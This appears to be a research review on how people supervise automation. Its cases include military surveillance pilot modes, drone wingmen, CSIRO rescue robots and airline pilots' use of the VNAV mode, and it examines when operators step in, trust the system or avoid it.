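The middle half of the scores leaves out the worst quarter of the missions, so it doesn't support the claim about a minimum standard. Collision Avoidance sometimes failed badly, because overlapping weapon ranges or approaching enemy ships could leave no steering command that satisfied every limit. The automated pilot gave no warning and flew on into the weapons' range unless the analyst intervened. Five unusually high damage scores came from such failures, and the researchers left another five extreme scores off their chart. Together,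 these would account for ten of the 27 harder missions flown with Collision Avoidance.

The researchers interpret the analysts' failure to intervene as over-reliance. This is plausible, but the analysts also had 20 moving ships to classify and no alarm to alert them to the problem.

After each mission, participants answered one question to test their situation awareness. On the harder missions, 70.3% answered correctly after flying with Waypoint and 44.4% after flying with Collision Avoidance. But they answered a different question after each mode: how many enemy ships had appeared after Waypoint, and which quarter of the area had the fewest ships after Collision Avoidance. The second question may have been harder, or people may have lost track of the ships once they no longer had to steer around them.

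The same problem affects the finding that awareness on the harder missions was best with Search Optimization. The researchers suggest that evaluating the AI's suggestions kept people involved. They may be right, but to show it they would need to ask the same questions after every behaviour.

*Attention-Tunable Safety Barriers for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Specialized Aviation Missions* (Jimenez Cortes, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate experiment that aimed to recover the time lost to Collision Avoidance. Twenty-one people wore eye-tracking glasses while they searched for stationary ships. The software gradually raised α to as much as 100 times its normal value while the analyst looked at the map display, and lowered it again when the analyst looked away. In the example above, a tenfold increase would let the aircraft keep flying straight until it was about 5.2 km from the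 ship.

This adaptive version kept damage low without lengthening the missions. Participants reported more workload than with ordinary Collision Avoidance, but less than with Waypoint. The method assumes that people looking at the display know what is happening. The 2024 experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because on its harder missions participants looked at the display more, but the share of correct answers about the situation fell from 79% to 61%.

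### The favourite and the least liked

Participants in the 2024 interviews clearly liked Collision Avoidance best. It gave them full authority over navigation while the AI helped with the weapons, which left them free to plan further ahead. They disliked Collaborative because it did not explain its decisions. They were neutral about Waypoint and Search Optimization. They wanted to be able to modify Waypoint's search pattern, and the patterns Search Optimization suggested didn't avoid weapons.

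The ratings confirm the dislike of Collaborative but not the enthusiasm for Collision Avoidance. Frustration differed significantly between the behaviours (p = 0.0005). It was noticeably highest with Collaborative and lowest, by a very small margin, with Waypoint. Mental demand, time pressure and effort did not differ significantly.

Authority over navigation can't fully explain why people preferred Collision Avoidance, because they had at least as much authority with Waypoint and Search Optimization. Collision Avoidance also took over a dangerous and distracting part of the work, and people seem to have wanted both that help and the authority.

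Their authority was not quite complete, either. Jimenez Cortes and colleagues describe Collision Avoidance as accepting any waypoint outside the range of an enemy's weapons. The participants in 2024 apparently didn't mind this kind of limit, perhaps because they could see where it applied. The map showed each enemy ship's weapon range as a circle and the automated pilot's planned detour as a trail of green marks. The limit also served a purpose the participants shared.

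Most participants said that in real life they would be reluctant to trust the automated pilot to navigate precisely near enemy ships, even though their favourite behaviour in the simulator did exactly that. They were more willing to trust it in open water.

### Not knowing why, or not having the last word

People may have objected to Collaborative because they didn't understand its refusals or because they didn't want to be refused at all. Agbeyibor and colleagues favour the first explanation because participants said in interviews that the lack of transparency was the main source of their frustration. But in an earlier talk on preliminary results, *Human AI Collaboration* (2024), Agbeyibor reported that frustration increased when the AI "denied user veto", which sounds more like an objection to losing authority.

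The experiment doesn't show whether operators were frustrated because they didn't understand the refusals or because they couldn't overrule them, since Collaborative, the only behaviour that could refuse an order outright, never gave a reason. Researchers could add one version that explains its refusals and another that doesn't but gives way if the human insists. If the explanation removed most of the frustration, the problem was a lack of understanding, and if only the right to insist removed it, the problem was authority.

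A third possibility is that Collaborative was frustrating because the human was responsible for avoiding weapons but couldn't always choose the route. Suppose the analyst sees that the search pattern leads towards an armed ship and sets a waypoint to avoid it. If the automated pilot rejects the waypoint, the aircraft takes damage the analyst was supposed to prevent. Anyone might find that frustrating, even with an excellent explanation.

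Participants on average rated their own performance highest with Collaborative, so their frustration does not seem to have come from feeling that they had done badly. The paper's discussion nevertheless treats the mode's behaviour as lowering perceived performance. Participants also set the most waypoints with Collaborative, though the difference just missed significance (p = 0.051). Some of the extra waypoints may have been second attempts at orders that the automated pilot had refused, which could look like enthusiasm in a log.

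Some complaints about control came from misunderstandings. Several participants objected that the automated pilot didn't turn immediately towards a new waypoint. It had accepted the order, but the aircraft needed room to turn, and the display showed a straight line to the waypoint instead of the curve it would fly.

A couple of participants even thought the aircraft's movements were deliberate suggestions, or steps towards goals of its own. They were unfamiliar with AI and had expected a highly intelligent agent. Participants without AI experience also tended to be less satisfied with the automated pilot. Agbeyibor and colleagues link this to higher expectations, but the comparison is weak because only six of the 27 participants had any AI experience.

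In his talk, Agbeyibor also describes a separate study in which nine emergency medical technicians and a doctor flew simulated medical evacuations with an automated pilot. They had to deal with obstacles, bad weather and a patient's emergency. Like the students who played analysts, they asked for more insight into the AI's decisions. They also wanted to speak to the AI so that their hands would be free for the patient.

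### Drone wingmen in late 2026

The US Air Force intends to have fighter pilots direct armed, self-flying drones called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). Trevithick (2026) reports in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* that the Air Force has ordered two designs into production, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44. It expects the drones to start entering service around the end of the decade and plans to have at least 500 by 2032.

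In October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command another drone, the MQ-20 Avenger, over a test range in Nevada (Defense One, *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight*, 2025). Army Recognition describes an exercise with the same two aircraft types in which the orders included waypoints and whole tasks, such as a combat air patrol.

In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot commanded a single prototype FQ-44 drone for the first time. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) quotes the Air Force as saying the pilot acted as a "quarterback" and gave the drone "high-level tactical directives". The drone's software then carried out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

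These directives are closer to calling a play than to waypoint control. The flight is good evidence that the software can carry out such orders, but the demonstration did not compare command modes and involved only one drone. Trevithick reports that proposals have ranged from three to eight drones per crewed fighter, and that it is unclear how many the Air Force now expects one person to manage.

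On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, warned a conference that connecting all these aircraft could overwhelm the people in charge of them. "I think we risk drowning people in the data," he said. He wants the pilot's decisions to be largely intuitive, and compared the ideal interface to a phone, which is complex inside but simple to use.

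This was Cropsey's judgment as a senior official, not a measurement of pilots' workload with drones, but it does point to a problem that high-level orders alone won't solve. Calling a play reduces the number of orders a pilot has to give, but the pilot still receives information from all eight drones.

His comparison with a phone is less convincing, because phone users don't have to notice when the software has made a dangerous mistake and take over from it. Collision Avoidance was simple to use too, but when it failed, the display gave the analyst no warning. A pilot's display would have to leave out most of the data but still show signs of trouble.

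### When the machine does something unexpected

Major Greg Search, a test pilot, was the first Air Force pilot to operate one of the new drones, a prototype FQ-42. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026) argues that pilots' training will lead them to reject some of the drones' best solutions, because traditional procedures teach them to treat unexpected behaviour as a malfunction. But an AI agent may find a good solution that its operator did not anticipate, which Search thinks is the main reason to use one. He predicts that without new guidance, operators under the stress of combat will "throw out anything they don't understand."

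This is expert testimony from Search, who has experience that very few people share. He doesn't report how often operators have overridden a drone, or how often they were wrong to do so. His example is of a justified override. On the first live flight of the autonomy software on one of these aircraft, the aircraft had to stay within an area at a set height and speed. It made an inappropriate turn, and Search ordered it onto a planned heading to reduce the risk of a collision.

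Some analysts in the crew simulator made the opposite mistake, leaving Collision Avoidance in control when it failed on the harder missions and flew into danger. The analysts were novices who risked only a bad score, so trained pilots might behave differently. Still, people under heavy demands on their attention can fail to stop a bad action as well as reject a good one.

Search proposes a manual for supervising agents that would apply to any aircraft using the same control software. The manual would rate tasks by their difficulty for the agent, which may not match their difficulty for a person. For example, an agent trained to support ground troops within a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a different mission than to the same mission in an area of another shape. Simulations would show how reliable the agent is at each task, and operators would compare the conditions it trained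 in with those they expect that day.

The manual would also account for how much attention the operator can spare. A pilot racing to intercept an enemy might be able to give a drone only one instruction every five minutes. Search would therefore rate a task as riskier if it needs more instructions than the operator has time to give. He thinks one person could land only one drone with a joystick but might manage hundreds patrolling fixed areas.

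Probabilities would likely be a better guide than instinct, but the manual would need to state how often surprising actions are correct, rather than how often all actions are. Suppose an agent acts correctly 98% of the time, and that 5% of its correct actions and 80% of its errors surprise the operator. In 1,000 actions, 49 correct actions and 16 errors will surprise the operator, so only about 75% of the surprising actions are correct.

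Whether the operator should intervene also depends on the stakes. If letting an error continue does five times as much harm as letting a correct action continue does good, she should allow a surprising action only when it is at least 83% likely to be correct. At 75%, stopping an action she doesn't understand is the right policy, unless she has time to find out more.

Better training might make her even quicker to intervene. If she learned to anticipate all but 1% of the agent's correct actions, about 10 of the actions that surprised her would be correct for every 16 that were mistaken. Surprises would be rarer, but most would now be errors. To write useful guidance, the Air Force would have to record which actions surprise operators during simulator training and how often those actions are right.

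## Rescue robots: when operators step in and when they hold back

An operator who takes over from a machine never sees what it would have done, so she can't learn how often its surprising choices turn out well. To address this, robotics researchers in Australia ran search missions in pairs. In each pair, the same operator could intervene in one mission but had to watch the robots work alone in the other.

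Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) based the missions in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* on the Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams of robots searched tunnels, caves and underground buildings for items such as ropes, backpacks and mannequins that stood in for survivors. A team scored a point for each item it identified and located to within five metres. The team from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tied for the top score in the 2021 final and came second on the tie-break. Its robots and operators also took part in the paired missions.

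### Steering the search without steering the robots

The competition allowed only one person to communicate with the robots during a run. According to the winners' account, *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022), this rule was meant to limit human intervention and push teams to develop more autonomy.

CSIRO's operators gave up most of their detailed control over time. According to *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021), the robots at first mostly went to waypoints and other locations the operator had chosen. Later, the operator picked a starting place and let a robot explore from there for long periods. By the time CSIRO tested the robots in caves, they were dividing the work among themselves while the operator guided them as a group.

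The team calls this last arrangement *directed autonomy*. The robots generate their own tasks, such as exploring an unvisited branch, and bid for them so that the best-placed and best-equipped robot does each one. The operator can add a task or mark a region of the map as a priority. A priority can also cover any path that passes through a region, which helps when nobody knows how far a tunnel extends.

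| Mode | What the operator does | Share of time when the operator could intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Drives one robot directly | 1.25% |
| Waypoint navigation | Sets points for a robot to reach | Not given separately |
| Directed autonomy | Adds tasks or priorities while the robots explore | 70% |
| Full autonomy | Gives no directions | 12% |

Robinson and colleagues counted a robot as stopped until its first use, so most of the remaining time probably passed before the robots set off. They also give a higher figure for teleoperation, 7.6%, but both are small.

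Directed autonomy resembles Priorities in the surveillance game, and it was about as popular. But the two operators here had each led about 50 runs and assisted in another 50, so they weren't avoiding full autonomy because it was unfamiliar. The 70% probably overstates how much directing they did, since a robot can follow a single priority for a long time. After one mission, an operator said he had given "a couple of hints where to go" and doubted that the robots had needed them.

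### Six pairs of missions

Four of the 16 missions were hour-long cave runs that the CSIRO team had already recorded, and there were no matching runs without an operator. Operators drove the robots by hand for less than nine minutes of those four hours, which made the researchers wonder whether the robots needed directing at all.

They ran the other 12 missions, each lasting half an hour, over three days at a test site in Brisbane. Fences and barrels created a different course each day, with 16 items to find. Each operator did two missions a day with three or four robots, first with permission to intervene and then without. In the second mission he still checked the items the robots reported, because their detectors produced many false alarms.

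| Course and operator | Items found with operator control | Items found by robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, operator 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, operator 2 | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, operator 1 | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, operator 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, operator 1 | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, operator 2 | 16 | 16 |
| Total out of 96 | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues give the second total as 81, which includes two items confirmed after time had run out.

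Seven of the 11 extra items came from a single pair of missions. A new obstacle had left only a narrow gap, and the robots working alone made little progress beyond it. One got through, but the software then generated no task that would have made it continue. The operator thought a couple of waypoints or a short spell of manual driving would have been enough. In the other five pairs, the teams with operator control found 76 items and the robots alone found 72. A paired t-test on all six differences gives a p-value of about 0.17, so these missions are better evidence that a small intervention can occasionally save a mission than that an operator usually improves the score, for which the evidence is weak.

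*Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes another competitor, which planned for very little human input but added joystick control after field trials because it was sometimes the only way to recover a robot. In the hour-long final, the team's supervisor drove robots by hand only when launching four of them and during five interventions. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) calls the interventions crucial.

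With operator control, the CSIRO robots covered 17,714 square metres, about 11% more than the 15,937 they covered alone. Most of this advantage also seems to come from the blocked course, because coverage ended up roughly equal in the other pairs. There were two emergency stops for safety with operator control and three without it, too few to show a difference.

Operators took longer to deal with what the robots found when they were directing the robots than when they could only watch. When directing, they looked at a detection after an average of 1 minute 43 seconds and took another 1 minute 41 seconds to report it. When only watching, they averaged 1 minute 8 seconds and another 31 seconds. In one mission with operator control, a robot detected the "survivor" after 43 seconds, but the operator did not report it until almost 14 minutes into the mission. In the matching mission, the robots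 took more than four minutes to detect the survivor, but the operator reported it six minutes sooner than in the first mission.

Part of this difference comes from the experiment's rules. Operators who could only watch were not allowed to correct an item's type or position, so they had less to do before reporting it. Reporting quickly was also not one of the team's aims. Still, a rescue service would care more about when somebody learns of a survivor than about when a camera first records one. Operators also rated mental demand, time pressure and effort significantly higher when they could intervene.

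### What the operators learned by watching

In interviews after each mission, the operators said they gradually went from managing the robots closely to trusting them. This happened faster because they watched the robots run alone on a course that the operators had just completed themselves. One operator said the lesson was to "just leave them be" unless there was a clear reason to intervene.

They had already learned that taking over can do harm. One recalled an earlier cave run, outside the 12 missions, when the operators lacked confidence in the autonomy and took manual control. The robots rolled over, which damaged their hardware.

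Watching also corrected some of the operators' predictions. On one course, an operator thought the paths the robots had chosen would leave them too little time to cover everything, but they covered it quickly. "I think I predicted incorrectly," he said. If he had been allowed to redirect them, he could have finished the mission believing that his intervention had saved it.

The operators became more willing to leave the robots alone as they came to expect better results from them, but they did not always understand the robots any better. They still found some of the robots' behaviour hard to interpret, even in missions that went well.

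After the blocked course, the operators were convinced that robots sometimes needed help at narrow gaps. After another mission, one explained that the robots could get stuck exploring open outdoor areas, because the software treated the large boundary of unexplored space as something to investigate. He wanted to redirect them because he understood this behaviour well.

Some operators' reasons for taking over had more to do with their emotions than with the robots. One operator thought he had intervened more because trouble with the robots had put him in a bad mood. Another mentioned "panic" when asked why he had switched to teleoperation with time running out.

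The operators recommended that newcomers watch the robots run alone before learning to control them, unlike players in the surveillance game's practice round, who could take control whenever they liked. Watching would show trainees how often a robot recovers from a situation that looks bad. They would also need to see runs that fail, or they might learn to wait too long. Nobody has yet compared operators trained this way with others, and the evidence for the idea comes from two men on the team that ran the system.

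### Why experts wait longer

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, studied people with a wider range of experience: 11 novices, 11 people with intermediate experience and five experts. Participants supervised a simulated robot in four tunnels. They all watched the same recordings, in which the robot eventually got stuck or failed to enter an unexplored passage. They could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint, which stopped the recording. The researchers later simulated how the robot would have responded.

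Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediates and experts. They reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stopping, coming close to a wall or returning to a place it had already visited. Experts gave the robot more time to recover and stepped in when it seemed inefficient or had clearly failed. Even so, one expert thought the robot might have returned to the most efficient task if given more time. One intermediate participant made it a rule to wait 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time.

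An invented example shows why such a rule makes sense. Suppose a robot can free itself from 70% of the places where it stops, and that half of these recoveries happen within ten seconds, half of the rest within the next ten, and so on. If the robot is still stuck after 10 seconds, the chance that it will recover without help has fallen from 70% to 54%. After 20 seconds it is 37%, and after 30 it is 23%. An operator who knows this can wait at first and step in once recovery has become unlikely. A novice who has never seen the robot recover has no reason to wait.

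When experts and intermediates intervened, the robot explored significantly more ground than it did alone. Novices' interventions brought no significant gain, and some of their waypoints made the result worse. Novices and intermediates often left the robot facing an unhelpful direction, while experts pointed it away from the place where it had failed.

In the third tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. It had little trouble until near the end, when it entered a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a shorter, unexplored one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. The mistake was easy to miss because the robot kept moving. With no obvious failure to alert them, operators had to know where the robot should be going to notice the error.

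Novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.2 for intermediates and 6.8 for experts, although only 19 of the 27 participants gave ratings. Some players of the surveillance game said they had not used Auto because they felt they did not understand it. A novice who confidently interrupts a robot that was about to free itself also makes less use of its autonomy, but would be unlikely to say in an interview that this was because they did not understand it.

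These results need repeating with more experts. The five in the study had one to five years' experience with CSIRO's own simulator, so they may have picked up that organisation's habits. The researchers grouped people by self-reported background. Participants could intervene only once, which may have led them to save the intervention for a serious problem. The statistical analysis also appears to treat each person's four responses as if they came from four different people, which makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are.

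Novices can still do well if they don't have to drive. *I call shotgun!*, an older study in which more than 100 novices searched with a real robot, compared a human driver supported by the robot with a self-driving robot supported by the human. It reports better performance when the robot drove, and the best results when the operator concentrated on the search and gave only occasional directions.

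### Letting the robot ask

Most of Jiang and colleagues' participants wanted the robot to tell them when it needed help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) reports the same group's later test of such alerts. Twenty people, mostly novices, supervised a real four-legged robot while also checking the objects it detected. The experiment compared three versions. In one, the robot gave no alerts. In another, it followed fixed rules, such as sending an alert if it had hardly moved for 12 seconds. In the third, it used a policy trained on earlier simulated missions, which tended to ask for help when the robot was unlikely to make progress alone and a human was likely to improve matters.

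| Average for a ten-minute session | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Number of alerts | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned requests produced significantly more exploration and a lower workload than either alternative. In effect, the robot supplied some of the judgment about timing that experts gain from experience, while participants still decided whether to respond and where to put the waypoint. Their reported trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the three versions.

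### Three levels of control in the field

A newer system makes it easy to step in at different depths and then let go. Oberacker, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *MOSAIC*, describe software that allows one operator to supervise a mixed team of robots on three levels:

- At the *mission level*, robots choose among objectives marked on a shared map, such as a place to explore or a rock to measure. The operator can add, move or remove objectives, which affects the whole team.
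- At the *task level*, the operator directs one robot, for example by sending it to a position or triggering a movement of its arm. The robot carries out the order by itself.
- At the *driver level*, the operator steers the robot or moves its arm directly.

Each robot's software repeatedly checks whether someone is driving it. If nobody is, the robot selects the objective with the most value after allowing for distance, battery use and the other robots' plans. The robot can therefore return to the mission without a new order when the operator stops driving it.

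The team tested MOSAIC in a Swiss quarry, in a 40-minute mission that imitated prospecting on the Moon. The mission resembled a rescue in some ways, with rough ground and an operator who couldn't see the robots directly. Water had damaged one of the five robots earlier in the campaign, so four took part. They succeeded in 14 of 17 attempted measurements (82%).

On average, the robots spent 8.45% of the mission under manual control. One scout needed it for only 0.1% of the time, while another needed it for 17%, mainly because of a software and networking fault. A robot with scientific instruments needed it for 12.4%, mostly for fine positioning before a measurement. The operator therefore stepped in both to rescue robots and to do precise work that the software could not yet do reliably.

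Each robot needed the operator for only a small share of its time, but together the four robots kept the operator busy for 78% of the mission. Manual control took 31.4% of the operator's time, troubleshooting 19.5% and active monitoring 27.3%. The total is above the 70% limit cited by Mitchell and colleagues. Oberacker and colleagues also report that the robots were 86% autonomous, but this figure includes only manual control and troubleshooting as human effort, not monitoring. Under the simplest fan-out formula, 86% autonomy would let one person run about seven robots, yet the operator was already heavily loaded with four.

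The operator also had to choose most of the objectives, because the robot that could detect rocks automatically was damaged. The researchers had in any case planned for the operator to guide exploration by placing objectives. Geologists at a second workstation helped choose the exact measurement points. "Mission level" therefore meant that the robots divided up tasks that had largely been chosen by people.

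The wheeled robot kept choosing objectives close to where it was, which could have looked odd to anyone who did not know its settings. The team had set a high penalty for long journeys because the robot had slipped on the wet ground in the days before the mission. An operator who knew about the penalty could leave the robot alone or change the setting. Without knowing about it, an operator might have taken over and driven the robot onto slippery ground.

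## Airline pilots and the vertical navigation mode

Airline pilots spend thousands of hours with their automation, far more than the novices who supervised robots in tunnels. Yet in the 1990s many of them did not use *vertical navigation* (VNAV) for much of the flight. VNAV manages an airliner's altitude and speed, and was one of the automation's most capable modes. Researchers have asked pilots when they use it and tested what they know about it, so it can help show whether people avoid modes they do not understand.

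### Who plans the descent

Pilots enter their route into the flight management computer as a series of waypoints, some with an altitude or speed restriction. When they switch on VNAV, the computer selects the target altitude and speed for each stage and decides how to use pitch and thrust to reach them. For the descent, it also calculates an ideal path that saves fuel and time while meeting the restrictions.

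Casner and Schooler (2014), in *Thoughts in Flight*, explain the calculation with an arrival into New York's John F. Kennedy airport. A Boeing 747 cruising at 39,000 feet has to cross a waypoint called HARTY at 16,000 feet, so it must lose 23,000 feet. At 2,000 feet per minute, this takes 11.5 minutes. If the aircraft covers 5.5 nautical miles per minute, it will travel

11.5 × 5.5 = 63.25 nautical miles

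during the descent, and must start down that far before HARTY. (Casner and Schooler give the speed as 300 knots, but 5.5 nautical miles per minute is 330 knots. At 300 knots the distance would be 57.5 nautical miles.) The computer also has to slow the aircraft to 250 knots by a later waypoint, which it must cross at 6,000 feet.

In the simpler modes, the pilot plans the descent and sets each target. She might estimate that she should start the descent at about 75 nautical miles, wait until the aircraft gets there, dial in 16,000 feet and 250 knots, and press the "flight level change" button. The autopilot then flies down to 16,000 feet. On the way, she has to check whether her estimate was good enough, and then she repeats the process for the next waypoint. In another simple mode, "vertical speed", she sets the rate of descent herself.

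VNAV has less freedom than Auto has in the surveillance game, because it is set to meet restrictions the pilots have entered. But it still decides when to start descending, how fast to fly and which method of control to use.

In 1997, Daniel McCrobie and colleagues reported on a survey of 203 pilots at a major US airline. According to *A Cognitive Engineering Analysis of the Vertical Navigation (VNAV) Function*, a 2001 NASA report by Sherry, Feary and colleagues, 73% of the pilots used VNAV in the climb, but only 20% used it in the descent and 5% in the approach to landing.

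### One button, six kinds of descent

Pilots can easily predict what VNAV will do in a climb. It either climbs at maximum climb thrust or levels off. In a descent, the same button can start any of six behaviours, depending mainly on where the aircraft is in relation to the ideal path:

- follow the path;
- return to the path from above after a late start, with the engines idling;
- join the path from below after an early start, usually at a fixed rate of descent;
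- hold an altitude;
- descend to an altitude in a way that protects the aircraft's speed;
- descend to an altitude in a holding pattern until the pilots end the hold.

The computer can switch between these behaviours without action by the pilots. For example, if the aircraft is following the path but going too fast, typically by 20 knots, VNAV stops tracking the path and controls the speed instead. Cockpit displays generally do not show this threshold. A label on the main display names the current method of control, but in the version of VNAV that Sherry and colleagues analysed, one label could stand for four different behaviours.

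The targets are also hard to predict. A typical VNAV system chooses its altitude target from 16 possibilities and its speed target from 26. Pilots generally know the few that come up often. Many of the others apply only in unusual situations, such as when a pilot sets the altitude dial below the aircraft's current altitude during a climb, which makes the aircraft level off immediately.

When a controller asks the crew to descend faster, a pilot may extend the airbrakes. That is a reasonable decision in flight level change mode, where airbrakes steepen the descent. But if VNAV is following its path, the aircraft will stay on the path and descend at the same rate as before. The airbrakes will only slow it down or make the engines work harder to maintain its speed.

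### Surprises and gaps in knowledge

The pilots in McCrobie's survey reported seven kinds of surprise when using VNAV in descent and approach. For example, VNAV started the descent too early, slowed the aircraft too early or too late, missed altitude restrictions or selected unpredictable speeds. The most common kind had happened to 78% of the pilots at least occasionally, and the least common to 14%.

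Only 20% of the pilots used VNAV in descent, so many of those who reported surprises cannot have been regular users. They had apparently tried it, or watched a colleague use it, and gone back to simpler modes. In the surveillance game, by contrast, some players avoided Auto because they did not want to experiment with it. A pilot who has seen VNAV miss a restriction may not understand why, but she has a practical reason not to rely on it.

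Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, surveyed 135 Boeing 737-300 pilots, and 45% agreed that the flight management system still had modes and features they did not understand. VNAV produced the largest group of problems. In 25 reports, pilots wrote that they could not picture the path VNAV would fly, so they could not always anticipate or understand what it did.

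One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but controllers told them to level off at 29,000. The crew did not change the cruise altitude in the computer. When the aircraft reached the point where it should have begun descending, it stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots. By the time the crew worked out why and started down, they were well above the planned descent path. The computer flew the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the path, and the rapid descent set off an alert at air traffic control.

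Sarter and Woods then tested 20 pilots on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits, and six were finishing their training. Most handled routine tasks well. But only nine of the 20 knew how VNAV controls speed while following its path, and only eight knew how it does so in its other main type of descent. When asked how they would abandon a take-off at low speed, 16 did not mention disconnecting the automatic throttles, which would otherwise have pushed the power up again.

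Some of the pilots had been unaware of these gaps. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots get by with a few familiar methods and rarely meet a situation that exposes what they have misunderstood.

This is a problem for the claim that people avoid modes they don't understand, because they can avoid a mode for that reason only if they realise they don't understand it. A pilot who is confident but mistaken about how VNAV works may use it as readily as an expert would. Such mistakes can contribute to accidents. After an Airbus A300 accident at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994, investigators found that the crew had switched on the autopilot while the aircraft was in a mode for abandoning a landing, and had continued the approach. The causes they listed included the pilots' insufficient understanding of how to change or override the mode.

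Some airlines told pilots not to persist with automation they didn't understand. *Advanced Technology Aircraft Safety Survey Report* (Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, 1998) reproduces a Cathay Pacific policy that required crews in this situation to return to basic modes immediately, without analysing the problem. A pilot who switched off VNAV because its behaviour in a descent was puzzling was following this rule. Calling that disuse would be misleading, because working out what the computer was doing could have taken attention away from flying the aircraft.

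### When controllers change the plan

Sherry and colleagues attribute low use of VNAV primarily to a mismatch between VNAV and air traffic control, rather than to confusion. VNAV follows a plan made in advance, while controllers give instructions to suit the traffic at the time.

Controllers often change an aircraft's runway, speed or route as it nears an airport. With the simpler modes, a pilot can respond to a new altitude or speed by turning a knob and pressing a button. To keep using VNAV, she may have to type the change into the computer and check it, looking down at the keyboard during one of the busiest parts of the flight.

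In the Australian bureau's survey of 1,268 pilots, mostly from Asia-Pacific airlines, about half agreed that automation did not cope well with controllers' last-minute changes. When asked for a specific instruction that had caused difficulty, 27% described a runway change and 24% a change of speed. One pilot described four runway changes during a single arrival in London. Only a quarter of the pilots who received the questionnaire returned it, and those with complaints may have been more likely to do so.

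Even a pilot who understands VNAV perfectly may therefore have good reason not to use it. Suppose programming a descent takes 30 seconds of her attention, while managing it with simpler modes takes 60. If controllers change the plan and she has to switch to the simpler modes, she spends 90 seconds in total. VNAV saves her effort on average only if the chance of a change is below 50%. Near a busy airport, she might reasonably expect it to be higher.

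Pilots made this kind of judgement in Sarter and Woods's simulator test. When traffic required an unexpected descent from 29,000 feet, 11 of the 14 experienced pilots chose VNAV, explaining that they had enough time to program it at that height. For a climb to 5,000 feet soon after take-off, 11 of the 14 chose a simpler mode, which let them spend less time looking down. Their knowledge of VNAV could hardly have changed much within an hour, so the difference must have come mainly from the situation.

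But experience also mattered. Only one of the six new pilots chose VNAV for the descent from 29,000 feet, compared with 11 of the 14 experienced ones. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.02). Even when there was time to use VNAV, pilots less familiar with it tended to avoid it. In both of these tasks, most of the new pilots did not use the highest level of automation, although Sarter and Woods write that they tended always to use it.

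Pilots sometimes keep using automation even when it is a poor fit. In the Australian survey, 42% said they sometimes had to trick the computer by entering false data, such as 240 knots to make the aircraft fly at 250. Most of the tricks they described were for correcting the descent. Although VNAV was the feature that pilots in the survey liked least, these pilots still used the automation and knew it well enough to predict how it would respond to a false figure.

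### Why usage figures cannot separate the two causes

Two hypothetical airlines each have 100 pilots, who all fly the same number of descents. At the first, controllers never interfere, but only 20 pilots understand VNAV well enough to use it, and they use it on every descent. At the second, all 100 pilots understand VNAV, but controllers disrupt four out of five descents and the pilots use it only on the rest. Both airlines would report that pilots used VNAV for 20% of descents.

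| | Poor understanding | Poor fit |
|---|---|---|
| Descents flown with VNAV | 20% | 20% |
| Who uses it | The same 20 pilots every time | Every pilot, one time in five |
| Effect of better training | Use rises | No change |
| Effect of fewer late instructions | No change | Use rises |

McCrobie's percentages could reflect how well pilots understand VNAV, how well it fits controllers' instructions, or both. The fall from 73% in the climb to 20% in the descent doesn't show which, because VNAV is both harder to understand and harder to fit to controllers' instructions on the way down.

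To find out which matters more, researchers would need to follow the same pilots through quiet and busy arrivals. Casner and Schooler's experiment provides the quiet half of that comparison. They had 18 airline pilots fly the New York arrival in a 747 simulator, using whatever automation they liked. The experimenter cleared them for the whole procedure, and the paper describes no later changes to it. The experimenter checked every two minutes, and the pilots were using VNAV at 120 of the 144 checks (83%).

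We would expect this if late instructions were the main obstacle. But the 83% is a share of moments, while McCrobie's 20% is a share of pilots, and the two groups flew more than a decade apart, during which pilots may have become more familiar with VNAV. The evidence for Sherry and colleagues' explanation is only suggestive. They cite the Australian finding that air traffic control was the most common reason for working around the automation, which is not quite the same as a reason for leaving VNAV off.

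The two causes can also make each other worse. The crew who missed the start of their descent did so because a controller had changed their altitude and they did not realise that the computer needed the new figure. Other pilots told Sarter and Woods that after leaving VNAV to obey an instruction, they were not sure whether switching it back on would return them to their planned descent. A pilot who can't predict this may stay in the simpler mode for the rest of the flight, even if the controller gives no more instructions. In such cases, better understanding would increase the use of VNAV, even though the controller's instruction caused the original switch.

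### What pilots think about while VNAV is flying

Pilots who use VNAV should have more time to think ahead. Casner and Schooler tested this by asking their 18 pilots, eight times each, which of three categories described what they were thinking about at that moment.

| Subject of the pilot's thoughts | Simpler modes (24 answers) | VNAV (120 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| The task at hand, such as typing an entry | 50% | 27% |
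| The flight more broadly, such as planning ahead | 29% | 56% |
| Something unrelated to the flight | 21% | 18% |

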